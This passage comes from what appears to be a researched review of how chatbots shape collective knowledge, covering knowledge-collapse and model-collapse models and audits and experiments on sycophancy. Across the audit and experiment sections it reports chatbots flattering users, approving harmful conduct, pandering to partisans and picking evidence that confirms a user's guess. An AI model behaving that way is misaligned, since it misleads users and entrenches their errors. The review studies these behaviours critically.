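Nobody has measured the elasticity on which collapse depends. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary widely, because doctors and lawyers have licences, reputations and legal duties that keep them learning, whereas someone fixing a spreadsheet may stop learning once a chatbot can do it. To measure it, Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing teams or companies that adopt AI at different times and counting public contributions, such as shared explanations and documentation. A fall in visible contributions would not be enough to show that people were contributing less, because they might have moved the same discussions to private channels. The evidence from programming question-and-answer sites already has this problem. The proposed elasticity also measures how effort responds to the AI's accuracy, while the threshold of 4 concerns how effort responds to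 rewards, so the two numbers could not be compared directly. Short studies might also miss slow changes in professional habits.

The blogger Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no older people. Everyone in it lives for one period and learns only for immediate personal benefit. Real societies contain experienced people who teach and maintain standards, and who still have reasons to do so when a chatbot gives good advice. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, whose care for younger relatives helps preserve skills. In the equations, their work would have the same effect as AI's own discoveries, a steady addition that prevents complete collapse.

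This is a good objection to predictions of a sudden collapse, but it is weaker over several decades. Today's experts learned by doing the work that AI may now take from beginners. If beginners stop learning, fewer experts will replace those who retire, and the steady addition will shrink after a delay of perhaps thirty years. Robbins recommends paid roles in which senior practitioners audit and correct AI output. For these roles to last, somebody would also have to train the auditors' successors.

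Kallel and El Louadi recall that Socrates, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, feared writing would make people forgetful, and that printing and the internet each provoked similar worries. Societies adapted, which is a reason to think the latest prediction of decline is less likely to be right. But writing and printing mainly helped people store and share knowledge, and the knowledge-collapse model also predicts that better sharing does good. The model predicts harm from a tool that does people's reasoning for them, which Kallel and El Louadi accept is new. Past alarms therefore give some reassurance about this mechanism, but less than they give about technology in general.

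### When the AI gets worse as people stop learning

In the basic knowledge-collapse model, the AI's personal advice stays equally accurate however little the society knows. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) instead lets accuracy depend on what people do. In this model, each person needs to know facts that sometimes change. She can find them out herself, which takes effort, or ask the AI, which takes almost none. The AI learns from what people have written, and those who asked it write down what it told them. As more people ask, more of the AI's training text consists of its old answers, some of which are no longer true.

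People switch from finding things out themselves to asking an AI as long as asking benefits them more. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and the effort of finding it out subtracts 0.3, leaving 0.7. People will keep switching until the AI's accuracy has fallen to 70%, when asking is also worth 0.7. The average person is then no better off than before the AI existed. This is a version of Rogers' paradox, named after Alan Rogers, whose simulations showed that copying others may bring a population no lasting benefit, even when it takes less effort than learning for oneself. If 5% of facts change between model releases, accuracy stays at 70% only when about 12% of the training text comes from people who found things out for themselves.

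Unlike in the knowledge-collapse model, people here return to finding out for themselves when the AI becomes unreliable, which limits the decline. This assumes they notice. If a sycophantic AI's wrong answers pleased people enough to hide its decline, they would not go back. The claim that nobody gains also assumes that finding out takes everyone the same effort. When Le spread that effort evenly between 0 and 0.6, with 30% of training text written directly by the AI, accuracy settled at 81% and the average payoff rose from 0.70 to 0.84. People who found learning hardest gained the most.

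The average payoff is highest when people can test an answer and work out their own if it fails. It settles at about 0.93 if each test lowers a person's payoff by 0.05. This mix of asking and checking is stable because people who check do better as soon as the AI gets worse. Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, had already simulated people and AI learning from each other. By Le's account, they too found that the paradox disappears when people can override a bad answer by learning for themselves. Making claims easy to check against their sources would therefore do more to help society correct its errors than making a chatbot somewhat more accurate.

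Le tested the AI half of this theory on small but real language models. The models learned where 2,000 invented people lived, and each new generation trained on a mixture of current facts and text from the previous generation. When 30% of the text was current and 40% of the people moved between generations, models that started from scratch gave an outdated city for 8% of people, compared with 21% for models that built on their predecessors' memory. The human half, in which people choose between asking, checking and finding out, remains untested.

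Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, are more pessimistic. They find that AI can reduce average welfare when people use it for work they would have done anyway. In their model, pairs of people share the benefit of a joint product, and each can do the work, leave it to AI or do nothing. AI saves effort, but its quality declines as more people use it, because later versions train on its output. In their main example, half the population ends up using AI and average welfare falls from 2.5 to 2.25, because each user saves effort but slightly lowers the quality of everyone else's results. For tasks that nobody would have done without AI, such as transcribing recordings, welfare rises. The harm occurs only if quality declines quickly with use, and developers have ways to prevent that. In one of Le's experiments,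 models that trained on all past text as well as new text lost no rare words over twelve generations, while those that trained only on their predecessors' output lost four in five.

*Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (Nettasinghe and Zhao, 2026) combines several feedback loops in one model. The model tracks the size and quality of a public archive, the skill of people and of AI, and how often people ask the AI. Some settings produce healthy growth and others produce decline or repeated swings, depending partly on how strictly the archive screens AI text. The fit to Wikipedia suggests that AI contributions rose and human ones fell after ChatGPT's release. A model with so many adjustable parameters can fit many histories, so the fit is weak evidence about which future is likely.

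### One AI for everyone, or many local ones

The amount an AI learns from people matters less if it learns mainly from one group. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this with the DeGroot model, in which each person starts with one piece of evidence and then repeatedly averages her opinion with those of the people she listens to. Everyone eventually agrees, but the shared opinion gives extra weight to people with many listeners. Suppose a majority is twice as large as a minority, and people are ten times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. The majority's evidence then gets 78% of the weight, although it makes up 67% of the total.

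An AI that averages everyone's opinions and reports the result could correct this imbalance by giving the minority more weight. The right correction depends on how segregated the society is and how much each group relies on the AI, which developers don't know precisely. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore asked whether any single weighting would improve on having no AI across a range of plausible societies. They proved that some weightings do if the AI updates slowly enough, but that above a certain speed essentially none does. A fast AI absorbs opinions that it has just influenced and that already overrepresent the majority, then feeds them back, while a slow one keeps more of the earlier, more independent opinions.

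Giving the minority more weight in an AI's training helps at moderate levels of segregation, but it overcorrects when the groups mix freely and fails when they hardly talk. Too much weight on the majority makes the shared opinion worse at every level of segregation. In the example above, this happens when more than 80% of the AI's training weight comes from the majority.

The finding about speed needs care because people in this model receive evidence only once, at the start, so an AI that updates slowly misses nothing. In a world like Le's, where facts change, it would repeat old answers. "Updating" here also means retraining on current opinions, so the theorem gives no reason to delay adding new measurements or corrected facts. The theorem also covers a wide range of societies. In the example, that range must include some where people are more than 40 times as likely to have ties within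 their own group as outside it, though Acemoglu and colleagues say their result doesn't strictly need such extremes.

They then compare one global AI with several local ones, each of which learns about one topic from the community that knows it first-hand. The local AIs always improve learning compared with having no AI. Replacing them with a single global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic, because giving more weight to the experts on one topic leaves too little for the experts on another. These results follow fairly directly from the assumption that each local AI learns from the right people. In practice, someone has to identify those people, and a community can be wrong about its own affairs. A global AI would also avoid the problem if it could identify which group knew more about each topic.

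Having many AIs preserves variety. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulated 100 writers and found that diversity of language was about three times as high when the AI adapted fully to each writer as when it adapted only to the whole population. But personalisation differs from local expertise. An AI that adapts to a community of nurses can pick up what nurses know, while one that adapts to a single user's opinions mostly picks up what she already believes, including her mistakes. The DeGroot model cannot represent the entrenched disagreement that results from adapting to each user's opinions, because everyone in the model ends up agreeing.

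In Ghosh and colleagues' network model, each person is pulled by a sycophantic chatbot and by her neighbours, and together these pulls can keep a whole society in a false belief. In simulations with 1,000 people, a small number of well-connected "teachers" who moved steadily towards the truth led the others out of the false belief. If the teachers started out sufficiently wrong, a few who learned quickly did better than many who learned slowly, when both groups had the same total of reach multiplied by learning speed. The teachers succeed because they ignore social pressure and the model guarantees that they learn the truth. Equally stubborn and well-connected people moving away from the truth could pull a society into error in the same way.

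## How agreeable deployed chatbots are

The mathematical models take a chatbot's rate of agreement as given. Researchers measure it in real products by running audits, sending chatbots many prepared messages and scoring the replies. Audits from 2025 and 2026 found that chatbots readily approve of users' personal conduct. The results on politics conflict, and one widely discussed analysis found that chatbots moved people towards the centre.

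### Advice about personal conduct

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 language models on three sets of messages: 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, and 6,560 sentences describing conduct that could harm the writer or someone else. For the first and third sets, GPT-4o labelled each reply as openly approving of what the user had done or planned, openly disapproving, or neither. The main score is the share of approving replies among those labelled as approving or disapproving.

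The paper's headline figure is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, but a table in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint shows that the gap is in percentage points. On requests for advice, 39% of the human replies that took a side were approving. The models' rates ranged from 77% to 94% and averaged about 87%, which is 48 points higher and more than double the human rate. A relative increase of 49% would have brought them only to 58%. The 49 is probably an average of the gaps for the three sets, which were 48, 51 and 47 points.

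Most replies to the requests for advice took no clear side, and the score leaves these out. The counts in the preprint also allow a comparison that includes every reply:

| Who replied | Openly approved | Openly disapproved | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 19% | 68% |
| Average of the 11 models | 25% | 3% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 4% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18% | 5% | 77% |

The models openly approved about twice as often as people but openly disapproved only a sixth as often. Most of the 48-point gap comes from this shortage of objections. If the models had objected as often as people without changing how often they approved, their score would have been about 57%. If they had instead matched people only on approval, it would still have been about 79%. A shortage of objections is worse for error-correction than an excess of praise, because an objection might have shown the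 user a mistake.

The human replies came from professional advice columnists and top-rated comments on Reddit. Reddit's voters may reward bluntness, and a friend would probably have been gentler than a columnist or a Reddit commenter. So the gap between a chatbot and the people a user would otherwise have asked could be smaller than the table suggests.

For the second set, Cheng and colleagues chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and asked the models only for a verdict. On average, the models cleared the writer 51% of the time. In one case, people had left their rubbish hanging from a tree branch after finding no bins in a park, and GPT-4o called their intention to clean up commendable. But tossing a coin would have cleared 50% of the writers, so this result alone cannot show whether the models were flattering writers or judging poorly. We would also need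 to know how often the same models blamed writers whom the forum had cleared.

The models approved of harmful conduct in 47% of the replies that took a side, with rates ranging from 22% for Alibaba's Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek. One sentence came from a student who had considered pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work. Here too, most replies took no clear side, and only about one in ten of all replies openly approved. That is much less alarming than 47%, but a chatbot that helps with a bad plan without comment may also encourage the user.

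OpenAI's models showed this kind of sycophancy both before and after the GPT-4o update that the company withdrew in April 2025. Cheng and colleagues found that the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 91% on requests for advice, as did GPT-5, which OpenAI released after the withdrawal. All 11 models tested are now more than a year old, so these rates may not hold for current products. The tests also mostly bypassed the consumer apps, whose memory and standing instructions can change how a model replies.

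There is therefore good evidence for the first of the five steps, that assistants validate their users, when users ask about their own behaviour. In the same paper's experiments, such replies also made people more certain that they were right. But a private matter, such as a quarrel over rubbish in a park, differs from a widely held belief.

### Simulated partisans who argue

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, tested how ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, treat people with different politics. A DeepSeek model played users with five political identities, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, in a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone. These simulated users discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, with 100 repetitions for each of the 15 combinations of identity and tone.

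The simulated users received a list of beliefs on each topic and instructions to write short messages, like posts on social media. They never named their ideology, so the chatbot had to infer it from what they said. They tried to win the chatbot over, and ended the conversation with one codeword if they judged that they had succeeded and another if they judged that they never would.

In *AI Pandering* (2026), chatbots moved towards endorsing the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They did so most with extreme and confrontational users, and the change came early in the conversation. They also recommended different news sources to liberals and conservatives, and sometimes encouraged users to act on their views in the real world.

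Not all of this agreement is sycophancy. The simulated centrist believed that vaccines are broadly safe and that American elections are generally secure, and a chatbot that agreed was right. Even the populist's instructions included claims that a careful person might partly accept, such as that the electoral system "is vulnerable to manipulation and lacks transparency". A chatbot can grant that no system is perfectly secure without accepting that anyone stole an election. A chatbot that did this would, like Chandra and colleagues' truthful but selective bot, leave a populist feeling supported while giving a fact-checker little to correct.

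The simulated users were also unusually persistent. Most people who ask a chatbot about vaccines are not trying to change its position. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that Nogueira and colleagues found two to three times as much sycophancy in response to sustained argument over several turns as in response to a direct question. The 60% to 90% range therefore applies to committed partisans arguing with a chatbot, and it would be a poor estimate of π, the sycophancy rate in Chandra and colleagues' model, for an ordinary user.

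Using logs of real conversations avoids the need for simulated users but brings other problems. Bisbee and colleagues, who also examined the WildChat logs, note that the results may depend on who chooses to discuss politics with a chatbot and on whether the chatbot knows anything about them. If the logs show little pandering, the chatbot may only have known too little about the users to pander to them.

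### The same question from different people

More tellingly, *AI Pandering* found that the chatbots expressed different levels of confidence in identical factual claims depending on the user's apparent ideology. The evidence for a claim about vaccines does not change with the user's politics, so at least one group received a badly calibrated answer. This test also does not require deciding whether the user's opinion was reasonable.

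Timoneda's September 2026 experiment is the most careful test of this kind. It covered systems from six developers in 7,500 conversations, with users who were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity. Each user revealed that identity through small talk, asked a question, pressed twice for a direct answer, and finally asked the system to guess their ideology. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a control with nothing at stake, pineapple on pizza. Timoneda counted a reply that took no position as a refusal, so the results show which users each system would answer, as well as what it told them.

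Every system went along with the user on pizza. On abortion they behaved very differently:

- OpenAI's GPT gave every user an answer that mirrored the user's own side.
- Google's Gemma took no position with anyone.
- Anthropic's Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost nobody else, but did not move towards their views when it did.
- Grok accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers.

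On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems kept the same position with every user. Grok was the exception, accommodating climate sceptics the most. It also adjusted its answers on gun control for users who had never mentioned guns, apparently because it had inferred their general outlook.

These results weaken the claim that chatbots agree with everyone about everything. All the systems can mirror a user, as the pizza question shows, but most do not when the science or morality is settled. This is reassuring for collective error-correction, because it includes cases where a user's belief is known to be false. But false beliefs are hardest to correct before experts have settled the matter. If a chatbot treats such a question as a matter of taste, it will give people on each side the answer they prefer.

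Bisbee and colleagues found that chatbots pandered to users on vaccines, while Timoneda found that they held firm on climate change. The results may differ because users in Timoneda's study asked for a direct answer, whereas those in Bisbee's argued persistently for their own view. The claims also differed. Much of what conservatives in Bisbee's study said about vaccines concerned mandates and the honesty of regulators, where a chatbot has more room to agree. Testing the same system on the same scientific claim, once with a direct question and once with a user who argues for a view, could separate these explanations.

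Users can also get different answers without revealing any opinion. Timoneda cites a study by Urman and Makhortykh (2025) in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. This gap affects public debate in a similar way to flattery, though flattery does not explain it, because the people with most reason to ask about Putin's conduct got the fewest answers. Chatbots can also learn a user's politics from earlier conversations. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, a 2025 study of ChatGPT, created its Republican and Democratic users partly through the memory feature, which carries information from one chat to the next. It also used custom instructions, which a user writes once and the chatbot applies to every chat.

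An audit's results may not last long. Timoneda compared two versions of Grok and found that the newer one, Grok 4.3, had stopped accommodating liberals on abortion but still accommodated conservatives. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, described a study that put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost every day in 2024. The models were "sensitive to steering", and the traits they associated with each candidate shifted over time. From one week to the next, a developer can change how millions of people hear about politics, and users have no easy way to notice.

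### The case that chatbots moderate opinion

The philosopher Dan Williams argued in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (March 2026) that chatbots will mostly undo the damage social media has done to public debate. He wrote that social media shifted power from experts to the masses, and that language models "are a technocratising force" that shifts influence back towards expert opinion (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*).

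Williams bases his argument on how each medium works. On social media, commentators perform for an audience that rewards them immediately with likes and reposts, and recommendation systems amplify whatever is alarming or divisive. A chatbot talks politely to one person in private, according to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya's summary of his essay. A chatbot can also take a sceptic through the evidence and answer that person's particular doubts, which no newspaper or broadcaster could do. Williams was building on the journalist Dylan Matthews's claim that chatbots bring people's views of reality closer together. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* likewise argues that a handful of AIs now seem to be rebuilding a shared reality.

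Williams's premise that developers optimise chatbots for accuracy and usefulness instead of engagement is doubtful, because OpenAI trained its withdrawn update partly on users' thumbs-up ratings. He also calls his thesis "highly speculative" and says his strongest reason for believing it is his own extensive use of chatbots. But a philosopher who asks careful, open questions will see chatbots at their best, so his experience is weak evidence of how they reply to someone who begins by asserting that the last election was rigged.

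The journalist John Burn-Murdoch published a test of the idea in the Financial Times on 28 March 2026. He started with survey answers on policy and society, which came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). He then had simulated users discuss the survey's questions with the main chatbots and estimated where each user's views would end up.

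Burn-Murdoch reported in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* that all the chatbots nudged people away from extreme positions. Grok pulled users towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. The chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or about vaccines and autism, which are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population. Burn-Murdoch wrote that hardliners moved towards the centre, on average, even when the chatbot knew their leanings.

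A week later, a critique in UnHerd attacked the method. By its account, Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final opinion as a weighted average of the simulated user's starting position (80%) and the chatbot's reply (20%), rather than measuring whether anyone changed their mind. The 20% came from a study of chatbots that researchers had told to persuade people, which is not how most chatbots behave in ordinary use. UnHerd also objected that nobody has shown that a language model playing a user responds like a person, and that the column left out sycophancy.

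The last objection is unfair, because Burn-Murdoch did look at chatbots that knew the user's politics. The objection to the 20% is sound, but it affects only the size of the nudge, because any weight above zero would move people in the same direction. A more serious problem is that the formula makes convergence almost inevitable.

### How a chatbot can flatter and moderate at once

Suppose opinion on an issue runs from 0 on the far left to 10 on the far right, and a chatbot answers 5 when it has no information about the user. Once it learns that a user is at 8, it answers 6.5, halfway between 5 and 8. For a user at 2, it answers 3.5. An audit like Bisbee and colleagues' would show the chatbot moving towards both users.

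Burn-Murdoch's formula puts the first user at 7.7 after the conversation (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6.5) and the second at 2.3. The gap between them shrinks from 6 points to 5.4, so by his analysis the same chatbot would have moderated both. If the chatbot had answered 5 to everyone, the gap would have shrunk to 4.8, so flattery in this example halves the convergence but doesn't reverse it.

The two findings are compatible because one compares the chatbot's answer to a partisan with its answer to a neutral question, and the other compares it with the partisan's own opinion. Under the formula, a chatbot that agreed completely with every user would leave the gap unchanged, and only a chatbot more extreme than its users could widen it. Ordinary flattery therefore could not have registered as polarisation in this analysis.

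People may not move to a weighted average of their own view and the chatbot's. A user at 8 who hears 6.5 might reconsider, or she might notice only that the chatbot is on her side and become more confident. If her position stays at 8 while her confidence grows, a measure of position alone would miss the change. Auditing chatbots can't show which of these happens, so researchers would need to study users.

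Audits could at least separate mild agreement from agreement that pushes users towards more extreme views. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) sorts each reply by whether it challenges the user's claim, qualifies it, accepts it or amplifies it. The automated labels matched human ones with an average score of 87 out of 100 across the four categories. A reply that qualifies a claim gives the user something to consider, while one that amplifies it goes further than the user did. An audit that records only whether replies move towards or away from the user would miss this difference, which is the one that matters most for entrenched disagreement.

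Tests that ask a chatbot neutral questions are a poor guide to what it tells partisans. Timoneda's review includes one study in which 25 of 26 models scored as left-libertarian on a political questionnaire, and another in which models that leaned left on questionnaires voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. In a third, when researchers wrote a political persona into a model's standing instructions, the persona determined the answers and the choice of model hardly mattered. Developers' own tests have a similar gap. OpenAI's test rewords about 500 questions with five different slants, and Anthropic's asks for opposing sides of the same issue, but both use single questions and neither varies what the chatbot knows about the user over a conversation.

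### When everyone hears the same experts

If Williams and Burn-Murdoch are right, chatbots reduce entrenched disagreement but may lead more people to make the same mistakes. Williams accepts that expert opinion is sometimes wrong and that less variety of opinion could be dangerous. According to Hvylya, he also compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed about a century ago to gather facts and explain them to citizens and officials. Williams thinks technology companies have built something similar by accident while pursuing profit.

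Moving people towards expert opinion is a clear gain on most factual questions, because experts are right more often than the public. But it corrects only the errors that experts have already found. It could protect the errors that experts share, because the outside critics whom Longino thought necessary would hear a polite, persuasive explanation of the consensus every time they raised a doubt. Some of those critics would be right, and a chatbot that firmly repeats the consensus to everyone can't reliably distinguish them from the cranks.

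Competition between companies gives less protection than one might expect from the number of chatbots. In Burn-Murdoch's analysis, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek all leaned the same way by similar amounts, so a user who checked one against another would often get the same opinion twice. Grok leaned the other way, which adds some variety. But in Timoneda's experiment Grok conceded most to climate sceptics, so someone who used it as an independent check on the other three might only get her own view back.

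## What one conversation does to beliefs and decisions

The second of the five steps is that agreement makes people surer. Researchers test this by randomly assigning people to different chatbots, or to none, and questioning them after a single conversation. Three teams found that agreeable chatbots made people more certain or more extreme. But in the broadest experiment of this kind, Conlon and Schwardmann (*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 2026) found that an ordinary chatbot brought people's decisions closer together, even though it favoured whatever each person was already inclined to do.

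### Who was right in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues, who audited how readily chatbots approve of users' conduct, also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from Reddit. In each dispute, the forum had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read a reply that either approved of the writer's conduct or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The approving chatbot expressed approval about as often as commercial products do.

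Afterwards, everyone used seven-point scales to rate how right they thought they were and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table shows the average difference between people who received approval and those who received disapproval.

| Experiment | People | Belief of being in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
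| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people know much more about their own quarrels than about a story they have just read. People who received approval still felt 25% more in the right than those who received disapproval. In letters to the other person in the dispute, three quarters of those who received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who received approval.

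A warm tone made no difference to these judgements, and neither did labelling the reply as written by an AI or a human. People who believed an AI had written it trusted it less, but it swayed them just as much. Telling users that they are talking to a machine therefore seems unlikely to protect them.

The main weakness of these experiments is that every participant received a reply, and none of the replies were neutral. Cheng and colleagues explain that when they tried to write neutral replies, people often read them as approval. Without a neutral or no-reply group, we can't tell whether the gap of 1.04 points came from flattery making people surer, criticism making them less sure, or both. If most of it came from criticism, consulting a flattering chatbot would leave people little worse off than consulting nobody, but much worse off than consulting a frank friend.

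It is also unclear who was at fault in the real conflicts. Cheng and colleagues deliberately asked for ambiguous, low-stakes cases, so some people who came away more convinced they were right may have been correct. Better evidence of distortion is that the approving chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective, which is the information a user's own account is least likely to contain.

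### Political opinions

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 3,285 people in total. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot that affirmed their view, another with one that questioned it, and a third with one that had no special instructions. As a control, the fourth group talked about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment, with 1,019 people and GPT-5, covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

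The affirming chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the questioning ones had the opposite effect. People who had talked to an affirming chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants saw the affirming chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased. This matters for error-correction because people who take every objection as a sign of bias have a reason to ignore it.

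These effects came from chatbots instructed to take a side. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that Rathje and colleagues found no effect on political attitudes with standard models. This fits Timoneda's finding that most systems kept a fixed position on several contested subjects. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a chatbot can entrench political views in one sitting, but they don't show that ordinary products did so.

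In the third experiment, 1,183 people talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. Some of the chatbots gave facts for or against the user's view, while others only validated it or disagreed with it. This separated the effects of one-sided facts and validation, which agreeable chatbots usually offer together. One-sided facts accounted for most of the increase in how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation accounted for most of their enjoyment. If this holds generally, what people like about sycophancy is largely separate from what misleads them.

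### A guessing game with numbers

Batista and Griffiths tested the effect of one-sided evidence using a puzzle that didn't involve politics or pride. Peter Wason, who devised the card task, devised this puzzle too. Each player saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the hidden rule behind them. She might have guessed "even numbers that go up by two", but in this version the rule was only that all three numbers are even. The chatbot then showed her two more sets of three numbers, both of which obeyed the rule. After each set, she stated her best guess and how likely she thought it was to be correct, from 0 to 100.

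Whether the player can discover that her guess is wrong depends on which numbers the chatbot shows her. The set 8-10-12 fits both her guess and the true rule, so it cannot reveal the mistake, but 2-8-14 fits the rule and not her guess, so it can.

A player can reason correctly and still become overconfident if she is wrong about how the chatbot picks its examples. Suppose she assumes that it picks at random from all the sets that obey the rule, using even numbers from 2 to 20. There are 1,000 possible sets (10 × 10 × 10) if the rule is "all even", but only eight if it is her guess, "even numbers that go up by two". So 8-10-12 is 125 times as likely under her rule as under "all even", and seeing it should make her much more confident in her guess. But if the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because it matched her guess, it would have appeared under either rule, so she has learned nothing about which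 one is right.

The 557 participants were in five groups of roughly 100, all of whom talked to GPT-5.1. The table shows four of the groups.

| How the chatbot chose its numbers | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To break the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

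Players who used the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot deliberately confirmed their guesses, and players who saw random numbers found the rule five times as often. Random numbers may have helped more than deliberate counterexamples because one set can rule out several wrong ideas at once. A player who sees 2-8-14 can switch to "numbers that go up in equal steps", which is also wrong. Seeing 14-4-10 would rule out that idea too. Most players in the random group still failed, but they became less confident in their wrong answers, and lower confidence gives a person a reason to keep looking.

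In the fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to praise the player but not about which numbers to show, and 11.8% of players found the rule. That is twice the rate with the ordinary chatbot, although the difference could be due to chance in groups of this size. Praise alone evidently did little harm here, and the harm came from the choice of evidence, as in the third political experiment.

No group played without a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better alone. In Wason's original 1960 experiment, people made up their own sets of numbers to test, and they overwhelmingly chose ones that fitted their guess. An ordinary chatbot may therefore mislead people no more than they mislead themselves, and fail them by adding nothing they wouldn't have thought of anyway. The 57-point drop is also somewhat uncertain, because 16% of the random group left before giving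 a final rating, compared with 2% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 Americans in March 2026 and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30. They took the set from an earlier study by other economists, so they could not pick tasks that suited a particular result. The decisions included dividing $1,000 between savings and shares, estimating how much tax someone owed, forecasting a company's earnings and choosing how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Most of the decisions affected what participants earned.

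Participants first said which way they were leaning on each decision. They then made their choice either without a chat or after talking for about three minutes with a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or one also instructed to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning". The three conditions were randomly assigned across decisions, and every participant experienced all of them. The chatbots ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o.

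To measure the chatbot's bias, Conlon and Schwardmann had another AI model check each conversation against a list of 201 arguments, and they confirmed that its ratings matched those of human assistants well. Of the arguments the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported the participant's leaning and 38% opposed it. In all 30 tasks, the chatbot was on average more agreeable than disagreeable and more flattering than critical.

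Yet talking to the ordinary chatbot brought people's choices closer together. Without a chat, people who had leaned in opposite directions made final choices 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. Chatting moved each side about 0.1 standard deviations towards the other, narrowing the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, and ten were statistically significant at a lenient threshold. The gap grew significantly in only one task, in which people said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee. With 30 tasks and that threshold, chance alone would produce one or two such results.

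With the more sycophantic version, 77% of the arguments supported the participant's leaning. The gap was only 0.03 standard deviations smaller than without a chat, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The added sycophancy cancelled most of the benefit but did not leave people further apart than if they had decided alone.

Two conversations about a shared fund show how this can happen. Three strangers each had $3 and secretly decided how much to put in. Every dollar in the fund became $1.20, which the three split equally, so a contributor got back only 40 cents of each dollar. When one participant was leaning towards contributing little, the ordinary chatbot replied that holding back was tempting, but that if everyone did so they would all end up with less. This participant eventually put in $1.61. The more sycophantic version told another participant with the same leaning that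 past experience of ungenerous people was "a valuable guide", and that participant put in nothing.

The example also shows that convergence isn't always an improvement, since nobody can say that $1.61 is a more correct contribution than nothing. The evidence of improvement comes from the tasks with a right answer, where people who had talked to the ordinary chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller, a modest gain.

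The headline figure of 0.22 is probably somewhat too high. Three of the tasks offered only two options, so someone who would have chosen the option they favoured could only move away from it. Any added randomness in people's choices therefore makes the two sides look closer. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with people's stated certainty, the overall effect fell to 0.13. Participants also knew they could earn a bonus for engaged conversation, which may have made them listen more carefully than they would at home.

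### Why a biased adviser can still inform

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people have already thought of most of the reasons for their own leaning, so an argument on the other side is more likely to be new to them. Suppose someone already knows 80% of the arguments for her leaning and 20% of those against it. A chatbot that offers six arguments for and four against gives her, on average, 1.2 new arguments for (6 × 0.2) and 3.2 new arguments against (4 × 0.8). Although the chatbot is biased towards her view, most of the new arguments she hears are against it. With eight arguments for and two against, she would hear an average of 1.6 new arguments on each side.

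Those proportions are invented, but the measured effects follow a similar pattern. If the gap changed at a constant rate between the two versions and beyond them, a chatbot would start to push people apart once about 80% of its arguments supported their views. The user in Chandra and colleagues' model starts with no such stock of reasons, so her confidence rises whenever she gets more supporting facts than opposing ones.

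Other results fit this explanation. Across tasks, the share of supporting arguments predicted the effect on people's choices better than agreement did, and flattery predicted it worst. People who at first misunderstood a task moved more than those who understood it, though this could be due to chance. The convergence was no greater in tasks where people took longer, so the extra time for thought does not explain it.

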